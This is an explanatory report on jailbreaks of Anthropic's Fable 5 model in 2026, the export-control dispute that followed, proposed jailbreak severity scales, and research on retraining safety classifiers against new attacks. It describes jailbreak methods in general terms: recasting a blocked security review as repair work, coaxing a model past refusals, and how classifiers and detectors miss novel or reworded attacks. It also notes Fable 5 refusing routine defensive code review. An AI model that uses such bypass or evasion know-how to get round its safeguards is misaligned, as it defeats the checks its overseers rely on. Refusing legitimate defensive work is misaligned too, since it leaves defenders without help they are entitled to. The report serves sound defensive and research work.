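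Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, received the Amazon paper privately from Anthropic and described it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. By her account, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model to find, fix and test in this way.

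These descriptions contradict the claim that the jailbreak gave access to the model's full cyber abilities, and officials have published no evidence for that claim. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the technique. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, which relays the report, describes the basis for the suspicion as unclear.

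Anthropic's account also has a weak point. Its June 12 statement did not mention the exploit code. The company disclosed the code only on June 30, when it called the finding a borderline case involving routine defensive work. Yet its detailed policy, published in early July, lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable's classifiers should block. By those categories, part of what the researchers obtained seems to lie beyond the safety margin, even if weaker models could have written it.

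Anthropic and officials disagreed largely because Anthropic asked whether an attacker would gain anything from what the researchers had obtained, while officials looked at how capable the model behind the safeguard was. One official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, any gap in Fable's safeguards is worrying because an attacker might widen it.

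Results from the UK's AI Security Institute give that worry some support. Before the launch, its testers found a jailbreak that worked, within days, on harmful tasks with several steps. They did not complete a full, long attack, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, and the institute cautioned that the time it took did not measure how robust Fable was. Anthropic reported the result in its published document about the model. The US government did not act on it, so the June 12 order is harder to explain by a consistent rule that any gap in the safeguards is intolerable.

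Anthropic's conduct may have contributed as much to the suspension as the jailbreak did. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access "rather than dismissing [it] as isolated". Trust was already low. Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over military use of its models, and Herrera and Nolan cite reports that officials were unhappy about how many organisations Anthropic had let use an earlier Mythos model. A company on better terms with the government might have had more time to argue that its jailbreak was minor.

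### How Fable 5 came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but two days later the talks had stalled. Meanwhile, dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift its restrictions on Fable, CyberScoop reported. Moussouris said her colleagues had not yet read the paper, so the letter is better evidence of their view of export controls than of how serious the jailbreak was.

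On June 26, Lutnick exempted some trusted US organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the organisations were a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed restricted, so Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, became available again first, but only to users the government had approved.

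Anthropic's engineers worked with the government on the retrained classifier, which the company says blocks the Amazon technique over 99% of the time but produces more false positives. Moussouris had warned that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. The first claim looks too strong if Anthropic's figure is right. The second was more accurate, and in a later post Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from working.

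CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, its view weakens the case for the suspension. But Anthropic is the only public source for CAISI's view. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that officials had told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

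Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing his department's evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw Lutnick's letter, reported that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for its present and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, so he could still overrule Anthropic's judgement of a future jailbreak.

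### What counts as a jailbreak

Anthropic also argued that week with Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking AI models, who claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Pliny posted screenshots in which the model appeared to give useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also posted what was supposedly Fable's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

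Anthropic examined the examples and rejected the claim. It told SecurityWeek that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A spokesperson said that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny had got the model to continue after it declined, which Anthropic called a longstanding limitation of nearly all language models, but the separate classifiers were still working.

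Screenshots from Fable 5 are unreliable evidence of a jailbreak. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it falls back to an older model, and someone who misses the notice about the switch can mistake the older model's answer for a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic can check its records to see which model wrote an answer, but outsiders who have only a screenshot usually can't tell.

Anthropic defined jailbreaks more narrowly in its reply to Pliny than it did three weeks later. On June 30 it defined them as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and it counted training the model to decline among those safeguards. It also included "minor" jailbreaks, which stay within the safety margin. Under that definition, talking Fable out of a refusal could count as a jailbreak even if the answer was useless to an attacker. Anthropic's reply to Pliny is therefore more persuasive as a claim that the finding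 was unimportant than as a claim that no jailbreak occurred.

People disagreed in a similar way about the Amazon finding. Anthropic eventually called it a minor jailbreak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that it was not a jailbreak, because the system had worked as intended.

Definitions also affect the totals that companies advertise. *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11*, by the bug-bounty firm 0DIN, reports that 11 techniques from the firm's catalogue worked on Fable 5 before the suspension cut testing short. 0DIN counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic could still truthfully report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Readers need to know what each technique unlocked before drawing any conclusion about safety.

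### Anthropic's draft severity scale

When it brought Fable 5 back, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In early July Anthropic published a first version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The highest score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
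- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. It scores full marks if it is already public, and 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

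The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while one that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

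After the scores are added, people may raise the level but never lower it, a rule that allows for cases where a simple sum understates a dangerous finding. Suppose a jailbreak leads a model to one unknown, critical flaw in software that millions of companies run. The jailbreak could score 4 for capability gain and 0 for breadth, and close to 0 on the other axes if the technique was secret and hard to use. A jailbreak with middling scores on every axis could easily have a higher total. Anthropic also allows a higher level when no quick fix exists or when the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other unfixed ones.

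Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let someone use a model to discover the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would provide no capability gain today, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon finding would probably rate CJS-0 or CJS-1, at or near the bottom of the scale, even though it led to a major product going offline worldwide. If every model Anthropic tested could do what Fable 5 did, the capability gain was close to zero.

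A good argument for a moving baseline is that blocking an answer on Fable achieves little if an attacker can get it from another model. But the baseline also lets a developer excuse its own weak safeguards by pointing to weak ones elsewhere. As more companies release capable models that are easy to misuse, each jailbreak of a better-guarded model scores lower, even though the harm to a victim is unchanged. The score also depends heavily on which tools are used for comparison. A weaker model that finds a flaw once in a hundred tries, or only when an expert tells it where to look, is not equal to one that finds it every time.

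Because discoverability counts toward a jailbreak's severity score, a researcher who keeps the technique confidential instead of publishing it helps to lower the score. The lower score is a reasonable measure of immediate danger, provided no criminal has found the same technique independently. If the developer takes longer over the repair because the score is low, the researcher's discretion gives the company more time but leaves anyone who is already a target exposed for longer.

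Anthropic proposes to use the levels to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity. It set no deadlines for less severe ones in its June 30 announcement. The scale leaves out two of the four factors from 2025, the resources a repair needs and its effect on legitimate users. This separates the danger of a jailbreak from the burden of fixing it, but someone at the company still has to weigh the two against each other. In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft.

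### Other ways to rate a jailbreak

Four days before Anthropic announced its four criteria, CNAS proposed four axes. The two sets largely overlap but differ somewhat in emphasis.

| Question about the jailbreak | Anthropic's draft scale | CNAS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What does the output give an attacker? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth, within cyberattacks | Universality, within one field or across several |
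| Does it work over long conversations and tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much skill does it take to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly under diffusion |
| How many people can obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that gets one answer is less dangerous than one that keeps an AI agent working on an attack for hours. The UK testers' results on Fable 5 differed in depth. CNAS also covers weapons and other subjects, while Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks. But CNAS offers no scores and no way to combine the axes, so two officials could easily rank the same jailbreak differently.

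CNAS is more specific about who should decide. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process that takes in new jailbreaks, reproduces them, tries them on other companies' models and judges their severity. Depending on the risk, the government could then ask for a repair, limit access to people who have verified their identity, or cut off public access. Under this process, officials in June would have checked whether other models could do the same before deciding on an order. Anthropic ran that comparison itself and published the full results after the model had been offline for more than two weeks.

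The choice of axes can change a jailbreak's score substantially. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* measures how large a problem the industry has, on a scale from 0 to 10. The share of developers whose models the technique affects counts for 25% of the score, the share of models for 15%, and flexibility across subjects and the danger of the output for 30% each. A technique that works on every company's models can therefore score up to four points higher than one that works on almost none. Anthropic's scale measures how much one model adds to the problem, so evidence that other models will produce the same output lowers the score.

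All of these systems rate a technique without considering where someone uses it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* criticises this by comparing the systems with CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 rating for software flaws. For years, US agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The government has since replaced that approach for its agencies. Similarly, a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is a much smaller problem than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's live systems. The developer can't always see this difference, so each business that uses a model would have to adjust the rating itself. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, just as most didn't with CVSS.

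### Do developers grade their own flaws too low?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that companies grade jailbreaks against private rubrics also applies to the severity scale. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it rates will have a credibility problem, just as a scoring system run by software vendors would. Its author prefers a neutral owner such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. The author discloses being a founding member of the scoring system project.

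The evidence mostly favours the low grade Anthropic gave the Amazon finding. Moussouris, who has a reputation to protect and sits on a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department, thought the finding even less serious than Anthropic did, and nobody in government has published a technical rebuttal. Anthropic did have commercial reasons to grade the finding low. It had filed to sell shares to the public, investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and its newest product was at stake.

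Nearly all of this evidence came through Anthropic, however. The company chose to show Moussouris the paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Anthropic also picked the eight comparison models, ran the tests and relayed CAISI's opinion. An independent group could settle most of the dispute by repeating the comparison and publishing how often each model succeeded and how much help it needed.

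The rule against lowering a score prevents an executive from marking down an embarrassing result. But an assessor who wants a low grade can still get one earlier, by choosing comparison tools that make the jailbreak seem to add little and giving it zero for capability gain, which ends the scoring. Anthropic could make this harder by publishing its comparisons along with its scores, or by having someone outside the company score capability gain.

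Letting the government grade jailbreaks would bring in interests other than security. Senator Mark Warner said in CyberScoop that the administration's hostility toward Anthropic raised "serious questions" about whether security concerns were driving its decision. Officials who grade a jailbreak too high also cause disruption, which in June affected every Fable user and defenders who had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own software.

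The suspension has somewhat changed Anthropic's incentives, because dismissing a jailbreak as minor could now lead to another order. The company fixed the Amazon bypass even though it considered the finding harmless. But this pressure works only when officials hear about a jailbreak. Anthropic has promised to report "significant" ones, and its own staff are the first to decide which ones qualify.

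## How is a classifier retrained from a few examples?

Classifiers usually learn from many thousands of examples, but a bounty report on a new jailbreak might contain only a handful of prompts. To retrain a classifier, developers have a language model write more examples of the jailbreak. Anthropic's classifiers are already trained mostly on machine-written examples, so retraining them largely repeats the original process.

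### Building a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic made its first classifiers of this kind. Staff began with a constitution, a set of plain-English rules for what the classifier should block and allow. The published constitution for chemical weapons has a short section on harmful topics, which covers obtaining, producing and delivering the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. The section on harmless topics is much longer and ranges from the chemistry of baking to wastewater treatment. It even includes phishing scams and insider trading, because Anthropic wanted this classifier to react only to chemical weapons.

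Software then does most of the work:

1. A language model writes requests that cover every category in the constitution. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model for this, one it has not trained to refuse, because an ordinary model would decline to write the harmful requests.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to those requests, and another model filters out any refusals that slipped in.
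3. The software makes altered copies of the examples that keep their meaning. It translates them, paraphrases them and applies known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination.
4. Engineers add a pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers. Anthropic collected these from contractors, not from its customers' conversations.
5. They fine-tune a language model on the whole set, which means training an existing model further on one narrow task.
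6. They choose the thresholds.

Because the output classifier judges unfinished answers, it estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Each training answer is labelled 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Training minimises the error between this label and the classifier's estimate after each token, summed over all the tokens in the answer. A further term keeps the classifier good at ordinary language prediction.

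In live use, the system can't take back a decision to stop an answer. Anthropic therefore gradually changed the estimate during training from the probability at the current token to the highest probability so far. A single false alarm halfway through a harmless answer is then penalized for the rest of the answer, just as a real user would lose the rest of the answer.

The engineers tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. Under one limit, the classifiers could wrongly block at most an extra 0.5% of the longer conversations in WildChat.

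When Sharma and colleagues added examples generated from the harmless rules, robustness to attacks improved by over 40%, even though the classifier already had the general pool of harmless text. They attribute this to the classifier learning more precisely where harmless content ends. Engineers can then set a stricter threshold without blocking more harmless requests. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by adding rules for harmless topics that the previous version had wrongly blocked. Anthropic's August 2026 repair of Fable 5's biology classifier took the same general approach, beginning with a rewrite of the classifier's rules.

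People still have to decide what belongs in each half of the constitution, which for weapons takes experts in the field. They also have to check the generated data. Sharma and colleagues warn that poor attack examples can make a classifier worse. For the chemical weapons classifier, they left out attacks written by an automated red-teaming system because many of its supposedly benign examples were too close to the harmful categories.

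A classifier can misclassify difficult material even when its rules are good. The chemical weapons classifier wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't capable enough to interpret the chemistry correctly.

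### What Constitutional Classifiers++ changed

Cunningham and colleagues kept this way of producing training data for the January 2026 system, but changed what the classifiers read and how much compute they use.

The old output classifier did not take the request as input. More training examples could hardly have fixed this, because a classifier can't separate a harmful answer from a harmless one if the two look the same without the request. The exchange classifier needed no new training method, because the engineers ran their standard input classifier on the request and answer together.

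The new system used about 50% more compute than the old pair because its classifier was larger and read more text. Adding a first-stage classifier that needs less compute, along with newer models and other efficiencies, cut compute 5.4-fold. Using a probe as the first stage cut compute roughly another eightfold, to 3.5% of the old pair's. A probe needs little compute because it reuses calculations that the main model has already made. For one of Google's open models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

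The labels used to train a probe describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same paragraph, and only one goes on to something harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared paragraph, even though that paragraph is harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues solved this by changing how much each token counts. They first average the probe's score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a block. They then weight the error at each position in proportion to exp(*z*/τ), where *z* is the averaged score and τ is a constant they set to 1. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so training barely penalizes the probe for scoring the opening paragraph as harmless. A high score in an exchange that stays harmless gets a lot of weight and therefore a heavy penalty.

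For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination catches more attacks than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The two-stage design can complicate a repair because engineers may have to retrain both the probe and the second classifier. If the probe gives a new attack a low score, the exchange never reaches the second classifier, so retraining only that classifier would not help. The probe needs relatively little data, since it learned as much from about a quarter of the training examples as from more. People still write the constitution and decide how suspicious an exchange must look before the system sends it to the second classifier.

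### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed the main idea behind quick repairs in November 2024, slightly before these classifiers appeared. Three of its five authors also worked on Constitutional Classifiers. The paper pointed out that attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release. It suggested that developers could watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class of them after seeing a few examples, instead of looking for a defence that never fails.

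Peng and colleagues start with one observed jailbreak. They give a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the jailbreak and a different harmful goal. The model summarises the jailbreak's strategy, then writes a new prompt that applies it to the new goal. They call this jailbreak proliferation and ran it up to 1,000 times for each strategy.

They then mixed the results with an equal number of harmless prompts from WildChat, about 5,000 or 6,000 of each depending on the model they were protecting. They used this set to fine-tune Llama Guard 2, a small open classifier from Meta that checks requests before they reach the main model. Training took a single pass through the data and adjusted only a small set of added weights, which takes much less computation than changing the whole classifier.

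Finally, they reset the threshold so that the system refused the same share of requests in the training data as before. Without this step, a retrained classifier could seem to have improved only because it blocked more requests of every kind.

Some of the generated variants were poor. When the model was told to write a prompt that would draw out bomb-making instructions, it once wrote one about how to build a warning device for a community emergency plan. The classifier still improved, so the method evidently works despite some bad examples, although Sharma and colleagues' warning about data quality suggests there is a limit.

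### How well one example worked

To test the idea, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark with six published attack strategies, ranging from encoded requests to long conversations. They ran the attacks against GPT-4o, a small Llama 3 model and a small Mistral model. For each strategy they also prepared an altered version, which they left out of the defences' training data, to imitate an attacker who adjusts a technique after the developer blocks it.

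They compared five ways of using the observed jailbreaks and their variants:

- Fine-tuning the classifier, as described above.
- Writing regular expressions, which are patterns that match particular sequences of characters, and blocking any prompt that fits one.
- Converting each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then training a simple statistical classifier on those numbers.
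- Leaving the classifier as it is, but showing it the five most similar known jailbreaks each time it checks a prompt.
- Adding a short reminder of the model's principles to the user's message before the model reads it.

Fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on the altered versions. For every 1,000 attacks of each kind that would have succeeded before, about 4 of the same kind and 64 of the altered versions would still get through.

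Most of that gain depended on the variants. When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on repeated copies of the single observed jailbreak, 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over the familiar and altered versions. When they made 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each strategy, the figure fell to about 1.3%. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut the success rate by about 40%, and some stronger models did worse than weaker ones. A developer with a limited budget would therefore probably do better to generate more variants than to pay for a more capable model.

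All five defences blocked more harmless prompts than before, though the increase with fine-tuning was very small. The test may somewhat understate that increase, because the harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may partly have adapted to that collection.

The benchmark also left out the hardest human task, because it supplied jailbreaks that were already known to work. In practice, a person or a monitor has to find the first example and confirm that it produced something harmful. Someone also has to list the harmful goals for the variants, choose a sample of harmless prompts that resembles real user requests, and set a target refusal rate.

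### Why fine-tuning generalised better than pattern-matching rules

With one example per strategy, the regular expressions cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold. Against the altered versions, they did much worse than fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues did not test why, but the way they produced the rules may explain it.

The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a pattern for each jailbreak and each variant. Software checked that the pattern matched the jailbreak and didn't match any prompt in a fixed harmless set, and Claude had up to five attempts. The researchers told Claude to write patterns that would also catch similar jailbreaks, but the software didn't test whether they did. The easiest way to pass is to match some distinctive wording, which an attacker can then change. Spam filters have the same problem, since a filter that looks for "free prize" misses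 "fr3e pr1ze".

Unlike regular expressions, a fine-tuned classifier builds on earlier training. Llama Guard 2 is a language model, so it had already learned from a large body of text that very different wordings can mean the same thing, and Meta had then trained it to recognise harmful requests. The variants differ in subject and wording but share a strategy, so it is useful for the classifier to learn that strategy. Consistent with this, adding variants cut the attack success rate about ninefold with fine-tuning but only about twofold with regular expressions.

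Matching that doesn't depend on exact wording isn't enough by itself, though. The method that represented prompts as lists of numbers had this flexibility, but it also lost much of its effect on the altered versions. It used a small general-purpose model to produce the numbers and trained only a simple classifier on top, so it was less able to learn what the attacks had in common.

Patterns are still useful because an engineer can read one, see exactly what it blocks and remove it if it causes trouble. In May 2025, Anthropic listed filtering by regular expressions among the extra layers it might add if jailbreaks became too common or too hard to fix.

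### Anthropic's test on later attacks

Anthropic also tried jailbreak proliferation on about 16,000 prompts that people had written while red-teaming its first constitutional classifiers. It divided the prompts in half by date, generated variants of the attacks in the earlier half, trained a classifier on them and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Deploying it could add days.

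This test is more realistic than Peng and colleagues' benchmark because it divides the prompts by date. The later attacks came from people who had gained experience against the classifiers, whereas Peng and colleagues chose how each attack would change. But Anthropic started with thousands of prompts, not one example per strategy, so the test doesn't show how well a repair works on the day the first report arrives. The testers also wrote their later attacks against the old classifier and had no chance to look for weaknesses in the new one. Both halves of the data came from a programme with the same ten target questions, so the classifier may have improved partly by learning those topics.

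After retraining, the classifier's false-positive rate on the biology questions in GPQA rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, or about one more harmless question blocked in every 28. Anthropic thought the new classifier was probably blocking general biology more often, and expected that generating harmless examples of advanced biology would reduce false positives.

Resetting the threshold as Peng and colleagues did wouldn't necessarily prevent this. They matched the refusal rate on everyday conversations, few of which are likely to involve graduate-level biology. A classifier can keep the same average refusal rate on those conversations while blocking a small group of specialists much more often. Someone therefore has to know which groups a repair might affect, test the classifier on the work those groups do, and decide how many extra blocks are acceptable.

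### How detectors go out of date

These methods begin when somebody notices a jailbreak. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) asked whether a detector could instead keep up with new jailbreaks by itself, by retraining regularly on whatever users sent. The researchers, mostly from the University of California, Berkeley, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023.

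The harmless prompts came from real conversations, but the team built most of the jailbreak prompts to simulate real use. They took 76 jailbreaks from archived copies of a website where people shared and voted on them. For each day, they drew ten at random, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-rising totals, and attached a harmful request to each. Most of the remaining jailbreaks came from online forums. The data therefore show how the popularity of public jailbreaks changed over ten months, but are less informative about attackers who kept their techniques private.

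A detector trained on the first month of data and not updated got steadily worse. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. The miss rate was still low, but it rose even though no one had designed an attack against that particular detector.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own labels. The current version labeled the week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless requests, the software added them to the training data, and a new version was trained on the enlarged set. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless prompts, the detector that was never retrained missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while the self-trained one missed 0.3%. A detector retrained each week on correct labels for every prompt did no better than the self-trained one.

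The detector could improve by training on its own labels because jailbreaks changed slowly. A new jailbreak usually resembled earlier ones closely enough for the detector to label it correctly, but with less confidence. Retraining on that example restored its confidence and prepared it for the next small change.

Several attempts to save effort removed most of the benefit:

- With one week of human-labelled data at the start instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%. With correct labels every week, it caught 99.8%.
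- When the researchers also retrained it monthly instead of weekly, it caught 95.6%, barely more than the 95.5% of a detector they never retrained.
- When they kept only the half of each week's prompts that the detector was least sure about, it did slightly worse than a fixed detector, even with a full month of labels at the start.

People must therefore supply good labels for the first month. After that, the method needs no more human labels as long as attacks change gradually, but it fails when they change suddenly. Piet and colleagues tested the detector on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from their data. Among prompts that drew a harmful answer from the model, the detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Self-training could make this problem worse, because a detector that mistakes a new attack for a harmless request will then train on that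 mistake.

To find unfamiliar attacks, the researchers built a second system that tests what a prompt does. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request attached to it. It then attaches the suspected jailbreak to ten other harmful requests, each from a different category, and sends them to a model. If the answers cover at least five categories of harm, the system flags the prompt as containing a general-purpose jailbreak. It caught 51% of one unfamiliar kind of attack and 79% of the other.

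It also raised a false alarm on 1% of harmless prompts. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would be 10,000 alerts, far too many for a small team to read. Piet and colleagues suggest using the system to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could then add examples to the detector's training data. One confirmed example of a new technique would be enough to use Peng and colleagues' method.

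Their results probably overstate how well self-training works. They assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to get around it, which was reasonable for people copying popular prompts from a website in 2023. Someone who deliberately searches for prompts that the current detector misses could cause the sudden changes that self-training handles badly.

### Classifiers that read a written policy

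All of these classifiers store the rules in their weights, so changing a rule means retraining them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two classifiers in October 2025 that instead read the rules each time they are used. Anyone can download their weights. Each classifier takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A person updates the rules by editing the policy.

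OpenAI based them on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. To train it, OpenAI gave a model policies and content to label, and rewarded judgements that matched those of human experts. The aim was to teach the model to apply policies in general, including ones it had never seen. OpenAI says it can now update the safety policies it has in use faster than it could retrain a classifier.

The company uses this speed when it releases a new model, often starting with strict policies and adjusting them as it learns what the real risks are. A constitutional classifier can also start strict and be adjusted later, but each adjustment requires new examples and another round of training and evaluation.

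Safety Reasoner takes a lot of computation. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total compute. To limit this, the company runs Safety Reasoner only on content that its first-stage topic classifiers flag. In some cases it also lets the answer proceed while Safety Reasoner is still running, and intervenes if Safety Reasoner classifies the answer as harmful. A user may then see part of a harmful answer before it stops.

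Accuracy is a further problem. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the models had to apply several policies at once. The larger open model gave the right verdict on every policy for 46.3% of items, and Safety Reasoner for 52.2%. These figures understate the models' accuracy, since one mistake on any policy counts as a complete failure. But OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better, and suggests that training one may be worth the time for more complex risks.

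Editing a policy may help less against jailbreaks than against new kinds of harm. A new policy can quickly cover, for example, a chemical that nobody had thought to list, but most jailbreaks disguise content that the policy already forbids. A person can add a description of the disguise, but the classifier still has to recognise it in forms that the description doesn't mention. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's report don't establish how well this works, because they evaluated the open models as chatbots, a use that OpenAI advises against.

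Sharma and colleagues' experiments give some reason for doubt. They compared their fine-tuned classifiers with versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that received written instructions and, in one case, 32 examples. The fine-tuned classifiers caught more jailbreaks even though they used a smaller model. OpenAI trained its models specifically to apply policies, and that version of Claude had no such training, so the gap may now be smaller.

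A classifier that works from a written policy also shifts work from engineers to whoever writes the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) leaves the categories, definitions and thresholds to the user. Vague wording then causes errors that a classifier trained on enough examples might have avoided. But the policy's writer can read the model's reasoning, find the sentence that led to the mistake and rewrite it. OpenAI cautions that the reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that aren't in the policy, so it's a useful but unreliable guide to what went wrong.

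A developer could combine the two approaches by editing a policy on the day it learns of a jailbreak, then using the policy-reading model to label examples for a faster classifier. OpenAI recommends its policy-reading models for cases where good labels matter more than speed, so they would suit this job. People would still need to check a sample of the labels, or the faster classifier would learn the policy-reading model's mistakes.

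### Attacks unlike any seen before, and harm from a single answer

Proliferation generates variants of a known attack. This can prepare a classifier for the next version of that attack, but there is little reason to expect it to help against an attack that works completely differently.

The evidence is mixed on how well training a classifier on some jailbreaks protects against others. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical weapons classifiers on 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. The model blocked about 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without them. Anthropic takes this as a sign that fixing a weakness to one kind of jailbreak can also help against others. But Piet and colleagues' detector missed most attacks of a kind it wasn't trained on.

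Differences in how the two classifiers were trained may explain much of the gap. Anthropic's was trained using rules about dangerous content and could also check the answers, which may contain recognisable chemistry even when the attack uses an unfamiliar prompt. Piet and colleagues' detector checked only the prompts and was trained to recognise popular jailbreaks. If this explanation is right, examples of an attack are most useful when added to the training of a classifier that can already recognise harmful content. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who learn how a developer generates its variants might design attacks to exploit that process.

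Even a perfect fix comes after at least one jailbreak has succeeded. Peng and colleagues consider rapid response suitable mainly where each failure does little damage, so that the developer can fix the weakness before the harm adds up. They write that rapid response may be inadequate by itself where one answer could cause serious harm.

A simple mathematical model in Sharma and colleagues' paper shows how much the number of answers matters. In it, a weapon takes *N* steps, and an attacker using an unguarded AI model has a 95% chance of completing each one. With safeguards, the attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time, which still gives a 95% chance of completing the step, and a partial answer 40% of the time, which gives a 50% chance. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%.

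The safeguards reduce the attacker's chance of completing a single step only from 95% to 77%, but they reduce the chance of completing all 50 steps by a factor of about 100,000. Sharma and colleagues stress that the model is an illustration, since real steps differ in difficulty and people can recover from mistakes. But the same arithmetic applies when a developer repairs a safeguard. If the developer blocks a jailbreak after the attacker has had ten answers out of fifty, the attacker still needs the other forty. If the attacker needed only one answer and already has it, retraining the classifier protects only against later attackers.

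## How is an updated classifier tested and released?

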